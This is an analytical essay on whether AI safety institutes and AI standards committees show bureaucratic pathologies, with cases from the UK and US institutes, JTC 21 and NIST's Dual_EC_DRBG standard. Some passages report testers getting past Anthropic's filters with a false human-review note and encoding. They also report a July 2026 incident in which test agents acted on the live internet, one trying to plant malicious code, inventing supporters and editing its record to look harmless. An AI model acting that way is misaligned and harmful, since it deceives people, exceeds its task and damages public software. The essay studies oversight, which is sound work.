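AI companies have fixed weaknesses that government institutes found, so the tests have had practical results. There is little public evidence that any of Barnett and Finnemore's five mechanisms has become established. The most serious warning sign is an accident in July 2026, when the UK institute gave AI agents open internet access because its staff had not reconsidered a risk they had accepted with weaker models.

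### What counts as a tested model

An institute without legal powers can still influence what people mean when they call a model "tested". Its staff decide which dangers to look for, how hard to test for them and which results are alarming. The UK institute's agenda covers cyber-attacks but not bias, so a model could do well on everything the institute measures and still discriminate against job applicants.

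Other evaluators also use the institute's methods. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its free software for evaluating models. Researchers use Inspect to give a model a multi-step task, record what the model does and score the result. Another team can then repeat the test on a different model. By June 2026 Inspect had more than 240 contributors and a companion library of over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. A staff member at METR, an American non-profit evaluator, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

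Inspect saves its users months of programming and leaves them free to write their own tests and choose their own pass marks. The ready-made evaluations probably influence users' choices more than the software itself does, since a team in a hurry will run what already exists. In Barnett and Finnemore's example, World Bank staff derived their goals from the data they had always collected. Evaluators could similarly end up studying whichever dangers have a convenient test. A researcher could look for this by comparing the risks evaluators list in their plans with the tests they run.

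The institutes also work out common methods through an international network. Ten members, including the European Union, Kenya and the United States, launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Its members also aimed to suggest solutions to AI's risks "in order to minimize harm".

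The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement. It does not mention risk or harm, and it presents public trust as important mainly because people are more likely to adopt AI they trust.

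The network's new name replaces a purpose, safety, with a method, measurement. Diplomacy explains this change at least as well as a bureaucratic habit of treating testing as an end in itself. The British and American governments had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and all ten members could still work together on measurement. Testing and guidance had also been among the network's priorities from the start. Minutes of the members' discussions could show whether staff or governments proposed the new name.

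### Grading the evidence

The table grades the public evidence for each mechanism. "Documented" would mean that records show the mechanism at work. "Suggestive" means that the facts fit both the mechanism and an innocent explanation. "Absent" means that no public evidence shows the mechanism, which doesn't rule it out, because the institutes keep part of their work secret.

| **Mechanism** | **Question for the institutes** | **Grade** | **What would raise the grade?** |
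|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules as ends** | Do the tests inform decisions, or do staff only complete them? | Absent | Tests that staff keep running although nobody uses the results |
| **Universalism** | Do evaluators apply one set of tests where it does not fit? | Absent | A test that staff keep unchanged after it has failed in another language or product |
| **Normalised deviance** | Do staff accept exceptions until they become standard? | Suggestive | A series of warnings that staff saw and dismissed |
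| **Insulation** | Can outsiders show that an old finding was wrong? | Suggestive | Staff who ignore good outside evidence against a finding |
| **Cultural contestation** | Do groups of staff pursue different missions? | Suggestive | Contradictory policies that match the groups' training |

### Do the tests change anything?

Anthropic gave the American and British institutes early versions of the filters that stop people from getting dangerous help from its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past the filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. When testers got harmful conversations past the filters by encoding them, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that one method. Cavanaugh and Camilleri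 credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out.

These findings changed safeguards, but Anthropic's account does not mention delaying or cancelling any release because of a test. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, according to NIST, shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. The company therefore had a chance to act on bad results, but this does not show that it would have delayed or cancelled the release.

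The institutes often have very little time to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, gives the UK institute eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures need confirming. Under the EU's code of practice, as quoted in the list, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Three days may be enough to find a hole in a filter, but a company that allows only three probably does not expect the results to change its launch date. Because the company sets the timetable, short tests are better evidence of the institute's dependence on the company than of the institute's culture.

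However, release dates may be the wrong measure of success. The UK institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and a test can do that without delaying a release. If rules had become ends in themselves, staff might run the same tests on every new model because the schedule required it, and nobody could name a decision that depended on the results.

The French institute, INESIA, has published advice that would help prevent this. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA tells evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. An auditor could ask an institute these questions about its last twenty evaluations. If staff couldn't answer them for most of those evaluations, the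 grade in the table would have to rise.

### One set of tests for many models

Evaluators want to compare models, so they have a reason to give every model the same test under the same conditions, but the results can be misleading. Suppose two models attempt 100 hacking problems with identical instructions, and model A solves 40 while model B solves 30. The evaluators then spend a week adapting the instructions and tools to each model. A now solves 45 and B solves 60. The first comparison was fair in that conditions were equal, but it ranked the more dangerous model lower. The second is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, though it depends on the evaluators having tried equally hard with both models.

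The international network's first guide to good practice, finished in 2026, covers both problems. It advises evaluators on how to keep results comparable and how to draw out a model's best performance, which is called "capability elicitation". The members evidently know that a single standard procedure is not enough.

Tests can also miss risks that depend on language or setting. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a company may connect the model to tools that the evaluators never tried. The AI Security Institute's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI covers five languages, in text and speech. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing a whole AI product under realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

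Five languages still leave out most of the world's speakers, but cost and inexperience could explain that. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described evaluation as "a new and rapidly evolving science", and researchers in a young field usually start with the easiest cases. To show universalism, an investigator would need to find evaluators who kept trusting a test after learning that it did not work outside the conditions they had designed it for.

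### The accident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had set seven AI models a hacking challenge to compare a new simulated computer network with an existing one. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

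In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. Staff stopped all the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier.

Staff wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

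This admission resembles the early stages of normalised deviance. The institute also said it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the cyber tests look like an exception. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this accident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted access and missing filters.

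But the staff had reasons for these choices. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it might understate the danger. The instructions did not forbid the agents to deceive real people, and Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the need for such a rule "was not clear in advance", partly because the companies had trained the models to follow a written code of behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the problem as unsolvable within the rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the publication that the models had gone well beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

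One accident cannot show normalised deviance, because a single misjudgement or a sudden jump in the models' abilities could also have caused it. NASA's engineers had accepted damaged seals over a series of shuttle flights. The UK institute, however, said it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people, so its staff may have had no such warnings to explain away. Some critics thought OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face should have alerted the institute, but OpenAI disclosed it in July, which left the institute a few weeks at most to respond.

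To show the mechanism, an investigator would need the risk assessment for each generation of models, the logs of earlier tests and whatever staff wrote about them. Suppose an agent opened an account on a real website in 2024, and a manager noted that no harm resulted. Suppose also that in 2025 another agent sent a stranger a message, and a different manager cited the 2024 note to approve further tests. If staff had stopped recording such events by 2026, this would be a case of normalised deviance.

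The institute said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Any incidents it finds that nobody noticed at the time will be evidence of poor monitoring, since people cannot grow used to something they have not seen. If staff had reassessed internet access for each new model and approved it for fresh reasons, they would have made an ordinary error of judgement.

Since the accident, the institute has said that staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Their written justifications should be useful evidence in a few years. If staff are copying the same paragraph from one request to the next, granting access will have become routine again.

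### Who checks the old findings?

The institute described open internet access as common practice among evaluators of advanced AI. If so, its staff and most of the people qualified to correct them may have overlooked the same problem. Barnett and Finnemore call this danger insulation.

Outsiders have trouble checking an institute's past results. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details of tests that concern weapons or hacking. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train future models on the test questions, which would spoil the test. These are good reasons to withhold the details, but doing so makes some of the most important findings the hardest to repeat.

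Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, but could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model. Government institutes may have negotiated different terms.

An institute can have the same difficulty checking a company. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the institute could not check beforehand whether the new model was safer than Mythos 5, which was behind most of July's unauthorised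 actions.

Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director in September that MPs' July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. However, the committee was seeking evidence for an inquiry into AI and work rather than auditing old tests. The institute also moved to a new department and dealt with a security incident that summer, so the slow reply is weak evidence that it avoids scrutiny.

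The institute's response to the accident is evidence against insulation. The institute published embarrassing findings about itself and planned an independent review by METR. But METR builds its own testing platform on Inspect and employs people who do similar work, so it may share the institute's assumptions about what a realistic test requires. Security engineers from outside AI would be more likely to question those assumptions. Narayan told Parliament that the institute was drawing on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which should help with containment. Neither METR's review nor one by security engineers would show whether the institute's earlier findings about models were right. That would require another team to repeat a sample of old tests and compare the results with what people later managed to do with the same models.

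### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new American institute. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. It said the choice had come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and one source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process.

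The employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives priority to humanity's distant future. Critics of effective altruism say its concern with future catastrophes draws attention away from problems that people can already measure, such as bias.

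If the report is accurate, NIST had the kind of division that can lead to cultural contestation. Its scientists specialise in careful measurement, while Christiano came from a field that studies dangers that may not exist yet. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks". But he considered Christiano extremely qualified for the work President Biden had ordered on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

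NIST's public response did not address the alleged revolt. Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety in April. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "very pleased" to welcome the five appointees and expected them to help establish the science of measurement for safe AI. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, later treated the dispute as an early sign that politics was threatening NIST's neutrality. But McBride's account of the dispute came from VentureBeat, so it is not independent confirmation.

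Staff may have objected more to the hurried appointment than to Christiano's ideas. Republicans and Democrats on the House science committee had already criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. Contestation should also produce contradictory policies, but there is little public sign of them. The American institute's later guides are largely about measurement, and the international network designed its own guide to complement one of them, NIST AI 800-2. The newcomers may have adopted NIST's habits, or the two groups may never have disagreed much about how to run a test. Early drafts with comments from both groups, particularly on which dangers to measure first, would show whether the quarrel affected the institute's work.

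## Are AI standards bodies bureaucracies in this sense?

AI standards bodies resemble bureaucracies in their rules and expertise, but most of the people who write the standards are volunteers employed by other organisations. The bodies have few staff of their own who could drift from the mandate. The first European standard for the EU's AI Act came more than a year late, and the EU postponed part of the Act partly because of such delays. A short timetable and an unusually hard task explain the lateness better than the culture of a permanent staff.

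### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, counts 44 published standards and 48 in development. The European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. Companies cannot join, but a national body can appoint their employees to take part as experts.

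| **Step** | **SC 42 (international)** | **JTC 21 (European)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | A national body usually proposes a project; the members vote, and several must promise experts | The same, or the European Commission requests a standard |
| **Drafting** | Volunteer experts write drafts in a working group and answer comments | The same, with Commission officials observing |
| **Main vote** | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against | In the "Enquiry", anyone can comment through a national body; the national bodies then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more |
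| **Final vote** | Members accept or reject the final text; the committee can skip this if the main vote went well | The "Formal Vote", which works in much the same way |
| **Publication** | ISO and IEC publish the standard, and countries may ignore it | National bodies must adopt it as a national standard |

Both committees aim for consensus, which in standards work means that no important group maintains a serious objection. This doesn't require unanimity, but it can still take many rounds of comments.

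Some European standards gain legal force through a further step. If the European Commission finds that a standard it requested matches the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a public authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then lose this presumption.

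### Volunteers instead of staff

Barnett and Finnemore limited their 1999 article to intergovernmental organisations. They explained in a footnote that the theories they were arguing against dealt with such organisations and that Weber had written mainly about public bureaucracy. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and most of their members are not governments. ISO is also non-governmental, though some of its national members are government departments.

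The scope limit matters less if private bodies work the same way. Standards bodies clearly have two of Weber's four traits, since they have detailed impersonal rules for every ballot and comment, and their influence depends on expertise. But their hierarchy is weak, because the head of a working group can't order a volunteer to write a clause or dismiss one who refuses. Continuity is weak too, since an expert may have to leave when an employer stops paying for their time. The permanent secretariats are small and mainly run the process. Denmark's national body provides the one for JTC 21.

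The principals are also harder to identify. National bodies own the process and cast the votes. The Commission requests standards for EU laws, helps to pay for them, and can refuse to cite the result. It could also write its own "common specifications" to replace an inadequate standard. Many experts also work for employers with a commercial interest in the text. In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, these employers are third parties, even though they pay the experts' salaries.

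Staff drift therefore poorly describes most of what could go wrong in these committees, but some of the mechanisms of pathology could still apply. Engineers who have sat on the same committees for twenty years may share blind spots, whoever pays them, and may value a procedure because they know it well.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed the final text, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by 30 April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission amended its request in 2025 to match the Act.

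In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission's reply to a later inquiry, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The April deadline then passed. The committee knew that its experts were under strain. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) mentions a new policy paper with tips for managing stress from heavy workloads.

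The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in that autumn. On 30 September they stopped registering proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. In mid-October they went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two departures from normal practice, which were meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026:

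- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them.
- A standard that did well in the Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, and comments from the Enquiry would wait for the next version.

Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

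The Commission then proposed changing the law to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, so the pace of a private committee could have influenced when a public law took effect. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products.

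*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, lists the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also lists the slow creation of national authorities and procedures for checking AI systems, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, was ready at about the same time. It sets out how a company should organise its quality management, one of the ten areas in the request. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and the standard came out in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

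Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the EU had only gained time, because the Act still required too much of companies with high-risk systems. If that is right, finishing the standards will not remove the main difficulty.

### Procedure and timetable

Consensus takes longer when more people have to agree. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reported that over 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's meeting in May 2025, along with more than 1,000 people from the national committees that follow its work. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, described the committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory and predicted that the standards would probably not arrive until 2026.

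However, the committee's pace was fairly ordinary. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the first request to publication, and ISO allows up to 36 for a normal project. The Commission had allowed only 23 months for standards in ten new areas, and the Act was not yet in force for the first 14 of those months. Much of the "delay" therefore came from the timetable itself, though the other standards have taken longer than EN 18286.

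As the deadline slipped, the technical boards suspended parts of their usual procedure rather than defending it. This counts against the idea that attachment to procedure caused the delay and that rules had become ends in themselves, at least among the people in charge. The members who objected may have been more attached to the rules, but they also had a practical reason to object. Working groups and ballots give small participants a chance to influence a text, and a hand-picked drafting group may not include them.

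A different risk is that the shortcuts become normal practice. CEN-CENELEC called them "exceptional and temporary", which is how the normalisation of deviance usually begins. This will begin to happen if the boards allow the same shortcuts the next time a request runs late and nobody has checked whether they harmed the standards. However, the first standard seems to have had a final vote after all. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, shows that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June.

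### Company interests

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked who gains when governments leave rule-making to private international bodies. Every company wants the common standard to match what it already does, because its competitors then have to pay to change. Once a single body writes the standard for everyone, companies compete over it in that body's committees.

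Büthe and Mattli argued that success in international standard-setting depends on learning about proposals early and speaking with one voice, and that both depend on how a country organises standards at home. European countries typically have one national body that gathers views and takes them to ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations with only loose coordination. Surveys of European and American companies supported the prediction that European companies would be better informed and more influential, despite America's economic power.

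This theory depends little on Barnett and Finnemore's independent staff, because the important differences are among the participants. It also suggests that money matters most in the early stages, when few outsiders know what is happening. AI Standards Hub noted that getting a clear picture of the European drafts had required either inside access to meetings or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. Large companies can pay someone to attend every meeting, which small charities usually can't afford to do.

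The available figures on the makeup of JTC 21's membership conflict. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The official list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, so the group had to identify their employers in other ways. Two months later, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent experts a questionnaire, and the Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

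Both counts could be accurate if they classify consultants differently. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public bodies and charities. Counting the consultants as industry gives industry a 55 per cent majority, while counting them as independents puts 60 per cent of the committee outside industry. Which description is fairer depends on who the consultants' clients are, and nobody has to disclose that. The questionnaire may also have missed company experts who did not reply.

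Numbers are an imperfect guide to influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the European consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts and send formal opinions to the voters (CEN-CENELEC slides, 2026), but only national bodies vote. The EU gives the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000. This funding has to cover standards for all products, not just AI.

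Company influence more plausibly explains what the standards require than when they arrived, because even a committee full of company experts would not necessarily want delay. Companies with high-risk systems did gain at least sixteen extra months before the rules applied. But until lawmakers agreed to the postponement, those companies risked having to comply in August 2026 without standards to follow.

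Minutes and comment records could show whether company experts kept reopening questions that the committee had settled, but these records are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and asked for the same openness and conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and much of the necessary expertise with them. The need for expertise is a good reason to let company experts take part, but a weak reason to keep their employers' names secret.

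The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) announced the result on 25 November. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies dominate the committee.

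### Questions engineers cannot settle

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Engineers can test whether a ladder holds 150 kilograms, but no similar test exists for whether a recruitment tool respects people's rights.

Suppose a tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. A standard could set a maximum gap, which an auditor could easily check. But whoever chose the maximum would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. The standard could instead require the company to examine the gap and record its reasons for accepting it. That would leave the legal question open, and two companies with identical tools could reach opposite conclusions.

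Applied strictly, the Commission's review criteria rule out both solutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law, requirements that suit a standard for ladders better than one for recruitment tools.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how much the two ways of thinking can differ. SC 42 had already produced this international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and Europe could have saved time by adopting it. The Commission refused because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define it roughly as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that wrongly rejects a thousand applicants may face little risk in ISO's sense if none of them complains.

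SC 42 did not write ISO/IEC 42001 for the European law, and the Commission noticed the mismatch before citing the standard. The experts then wrote EN 18286 to replace it. The case therefore only resembles Barnett and Finnemore's universalism, in which experts apply a familiar formula where it does not fit.

EN 18286 also came first, which fits the view that questions about rights caused much of the delay. A quality management standard mainly requires a company to have procedures and assign responsibilities, so the committee could avoid most decisions about how much harm is acceptable. But the committee also had a related international standard to learn from, which would have saved time however difficult the legal questions were. Comparing cybersecurity with data quality would be fairer, because both need technical detail. If the committee settles cybersecurity quickly and keeps arguing about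 bias in data, questions about rights are probably the main obstacle.

Delays also happen without any dispute over rights. Smith pointed to earlier harmonised standards that had arrived late, and to parts of the AI request that had no established practice to write down. But a hard question causes more delay in a committee that needs consensus, because any important group can hold out for its own answer, so the difficulty of the mandate and the consensus procedure probably made each other worse.

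If the mandate was the problem, the delay was not a pathology, because the Commission and the lawmakers chose to leave these questions to standards bodies. They had reasons to, since engineers know the technology and a committee's decision about an acceptable gap attracts less anger than a vote in Parliament. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, wants a clearer boundary. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insisted that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights.

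### When NIST trusted the NSA

NIST, the agency that now houses the US institute, fits Barnett and Finnemore's theory better than JTC 21 does. NIST is a public body with career scientists and writes standards for government computer security. Its worst known failure came from relying on another agency's experts.

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three, and cryptographers had already found that its output was not quite random.

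The method used two fixed numbers that the NSA had supplied. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret third number. Anyone with that number could predict all later output from a short stretch of it. This finding gave NIST a strong reason to withdraw the method or choose new numbers, although it did not prove that the NSA had kept such a number. NIST left the method and the NSA's numbers in the standard.

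In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in one of its standards, and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014.

NIST's advisory committee asked a panel of outside experts to examine what had gone wrong, and published their findings in July 2014. The experts concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own. They wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. They did not recommend ending the relationship with the NSA, which NIST was required by law to consult.

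The standard was dysfunctional, because a security standard with a possible back door undermines its own purpose. The extent to which this was a pathology is less clear. If the NSA deceived NIST, much of the cause lay outside NIST. But outsiders published the weakness in 2007, and NIST had six years to act on it. Its habit of trusting the NSA's experts helps explain why it didn't. This resembles insulation, except that NIST's staff deferred to another agency's specialists instead of their own profession's shared view.

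International committees at ISO and IEC did no better, having included the same method in a standard of their own in 2005. The New York Times reported in 2013 that, according to an internal NSA memo, the agency had become that standard's sole editor. National votes offer little protection if most voters lack the knowledge or time to question a text that one well-funded participant has written.

The Commission faces a similar problem with JTC 21. It has chosen to review the AI standards with its own officials and the EU's research centre instead of outside consultants. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that these officials can say no to experts. But that was relatively easy, because the Commission could ask for a replacement. It will be harder in 2027 if a weak draft backed by hundreds of experts reaches the Commission a few months before the high-risk rules apply, while companies are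 waiting to use it.

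## Which rules could limit drift without inviting political control?

The most promising rules make an institute's work and the orders it receives public. They can expose staff drift, political redirection and capture without giving anyone more power over the staff. Rules about who controls an institute are harder to get right, because a rule that reduces one threat often increases another.

If a minister can dismiss an institute's director at any time, the minister can stop a director who spends half the budget on a pet subject within a day. But the minister can just as easily dismiss a director whose findings embarrass the government. A five-year term that ministers cannot cut short would protect both directors.

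The evidence so far favours giving institutes somewhat more protection from political control. Politicians made nearly all the documented changes to the US institute, and Lall found that international organisations that were more independent in practice tended to perform better. However, staff drift is hard to see from outside, so an institute with more protection should also have to disclose more.

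| **Tool** | **Staff drift** | **Political redirection** | **Capture** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission in statute** | Gives outsiders a fixed text to judge staff by | Helps: only the legislature can rewrite it | Little effect, unless companies influence the text |
| **Fixed term for the director** | Makes it worse if the director is the one drifting | Helps, if politicians respect the term | Helps when companies work through ministers |
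| **Duty to publish** | Exposes neglected subjects | Makes findings harder to bury | Exposes gentle treatment, but companies may share less |
| **Outside evaluation of past findings** | Helps: catches errors staff no longer notice | Little effect; harmful if politicians pick the evaluators | Shows whether errors favour companies |
| **Reports to the legislature** | Lets legislators question priorities | Reveals ministers' orders, if the report has to list them | Helps only if legislators ask |
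| **Sunset clause** | Forces a regular review | Makes it worse: politicians can let the institute lapse | Gives companies a date to lobby for |
| **Compulsory access to models** | Little effect | Gives ministers a power they could misuse | Helps: staff need not please companies |
| **Limits on moving between institute and company** | Little effect | Little effect | Helps, but shrinks the pool of recruits |

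A written mission does not prevent drift by itself. The IMF's founding articles gave Joseph Gold and Jacques Polak grounds to object when the Fund moved into new fields, but it moved into them anyway. Sunset clauses, which close an agency unless legislators renew it, have a long record in American state government. Texas has reviewed most of its agencies about every twelve years since the late 1970s, and its legislature has abolished some and changed many more. Such reviews are a useful check on complacent staff, but legislators might close an institute that has just criticised a powerful company.

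### Fixed terms and central banks

Central banks are the best-studied public bodies protected from politicians. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen replied that independence may not be the cause of low inflation, since both may result from strong opposition to inflation among a country's financial firms.

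The law may also matter less than what politicians do. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that in developing countries a central bank's legal independence had no clear link with inflation. But inflation was higher where governors changed more often.

A fixed term might not keep an institute's director in office in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. That agency can write and enforce rules, so the Court might treat an institute without such powers differently. But the National Transportation Safety Board is not a regulator either, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, more than a year before Brown's term ended.

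Voters can also tell roughly how well an independent central bank is doing from the monthly inflation figures, but no comparable number shows whether an AI institute understands the risks of AI. Giving an institute the same independence without a public measure of success would leave its staff much less accountable.

### Separating findings from decisions

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents, but it cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because an investigator inside the department might have to criticise the department's own regulators. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days. Recipients have accepted about four in five recommendations, but this figure is hard to interpret because investigators may avoid recommending anything they expect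 recipients to reject.

An AI institute could work in the same way. Its staff would control its findings and public statements, while ministers would decide how to act on them and reply by a deadline. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar distinction in November 2026. It wanted research institutions to inform decisions about acceptable risks, and a government that answers to Parliament to make them.

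Voters lose little control under this division, because the staff cannot block or permit a model. The division also makes responsibility clearer. The public knows whom to blame if the institute reports a serious danger and the minister does nothing.

Complete separation from government may not be necessary. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport but runs its own investigations. The UK institute could stay in the Cabinet Office if ministers accepted that they had no say over its findings.

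### Publishing and re-examining results

ABC News contrasted AI with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Published ratings push manufacturers to improve, though sometimes only on what the test measures. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, examined seven small SUVs with good ratings for protecting the driver in one type of frontal crash. Only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger, which the institute had not been testing.

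AI companies could do the same with published evaluations. An institute would therefore have to change its test questions regularly and keep many of them secret, along with details that could help an attacker. A workable publication rule might require the institute to list every completed evaluation publicly and give a reason for each result it withholds. If it completed twenty evaluations and published eight, readers would know that the other twelve existed and why their results were withheld.

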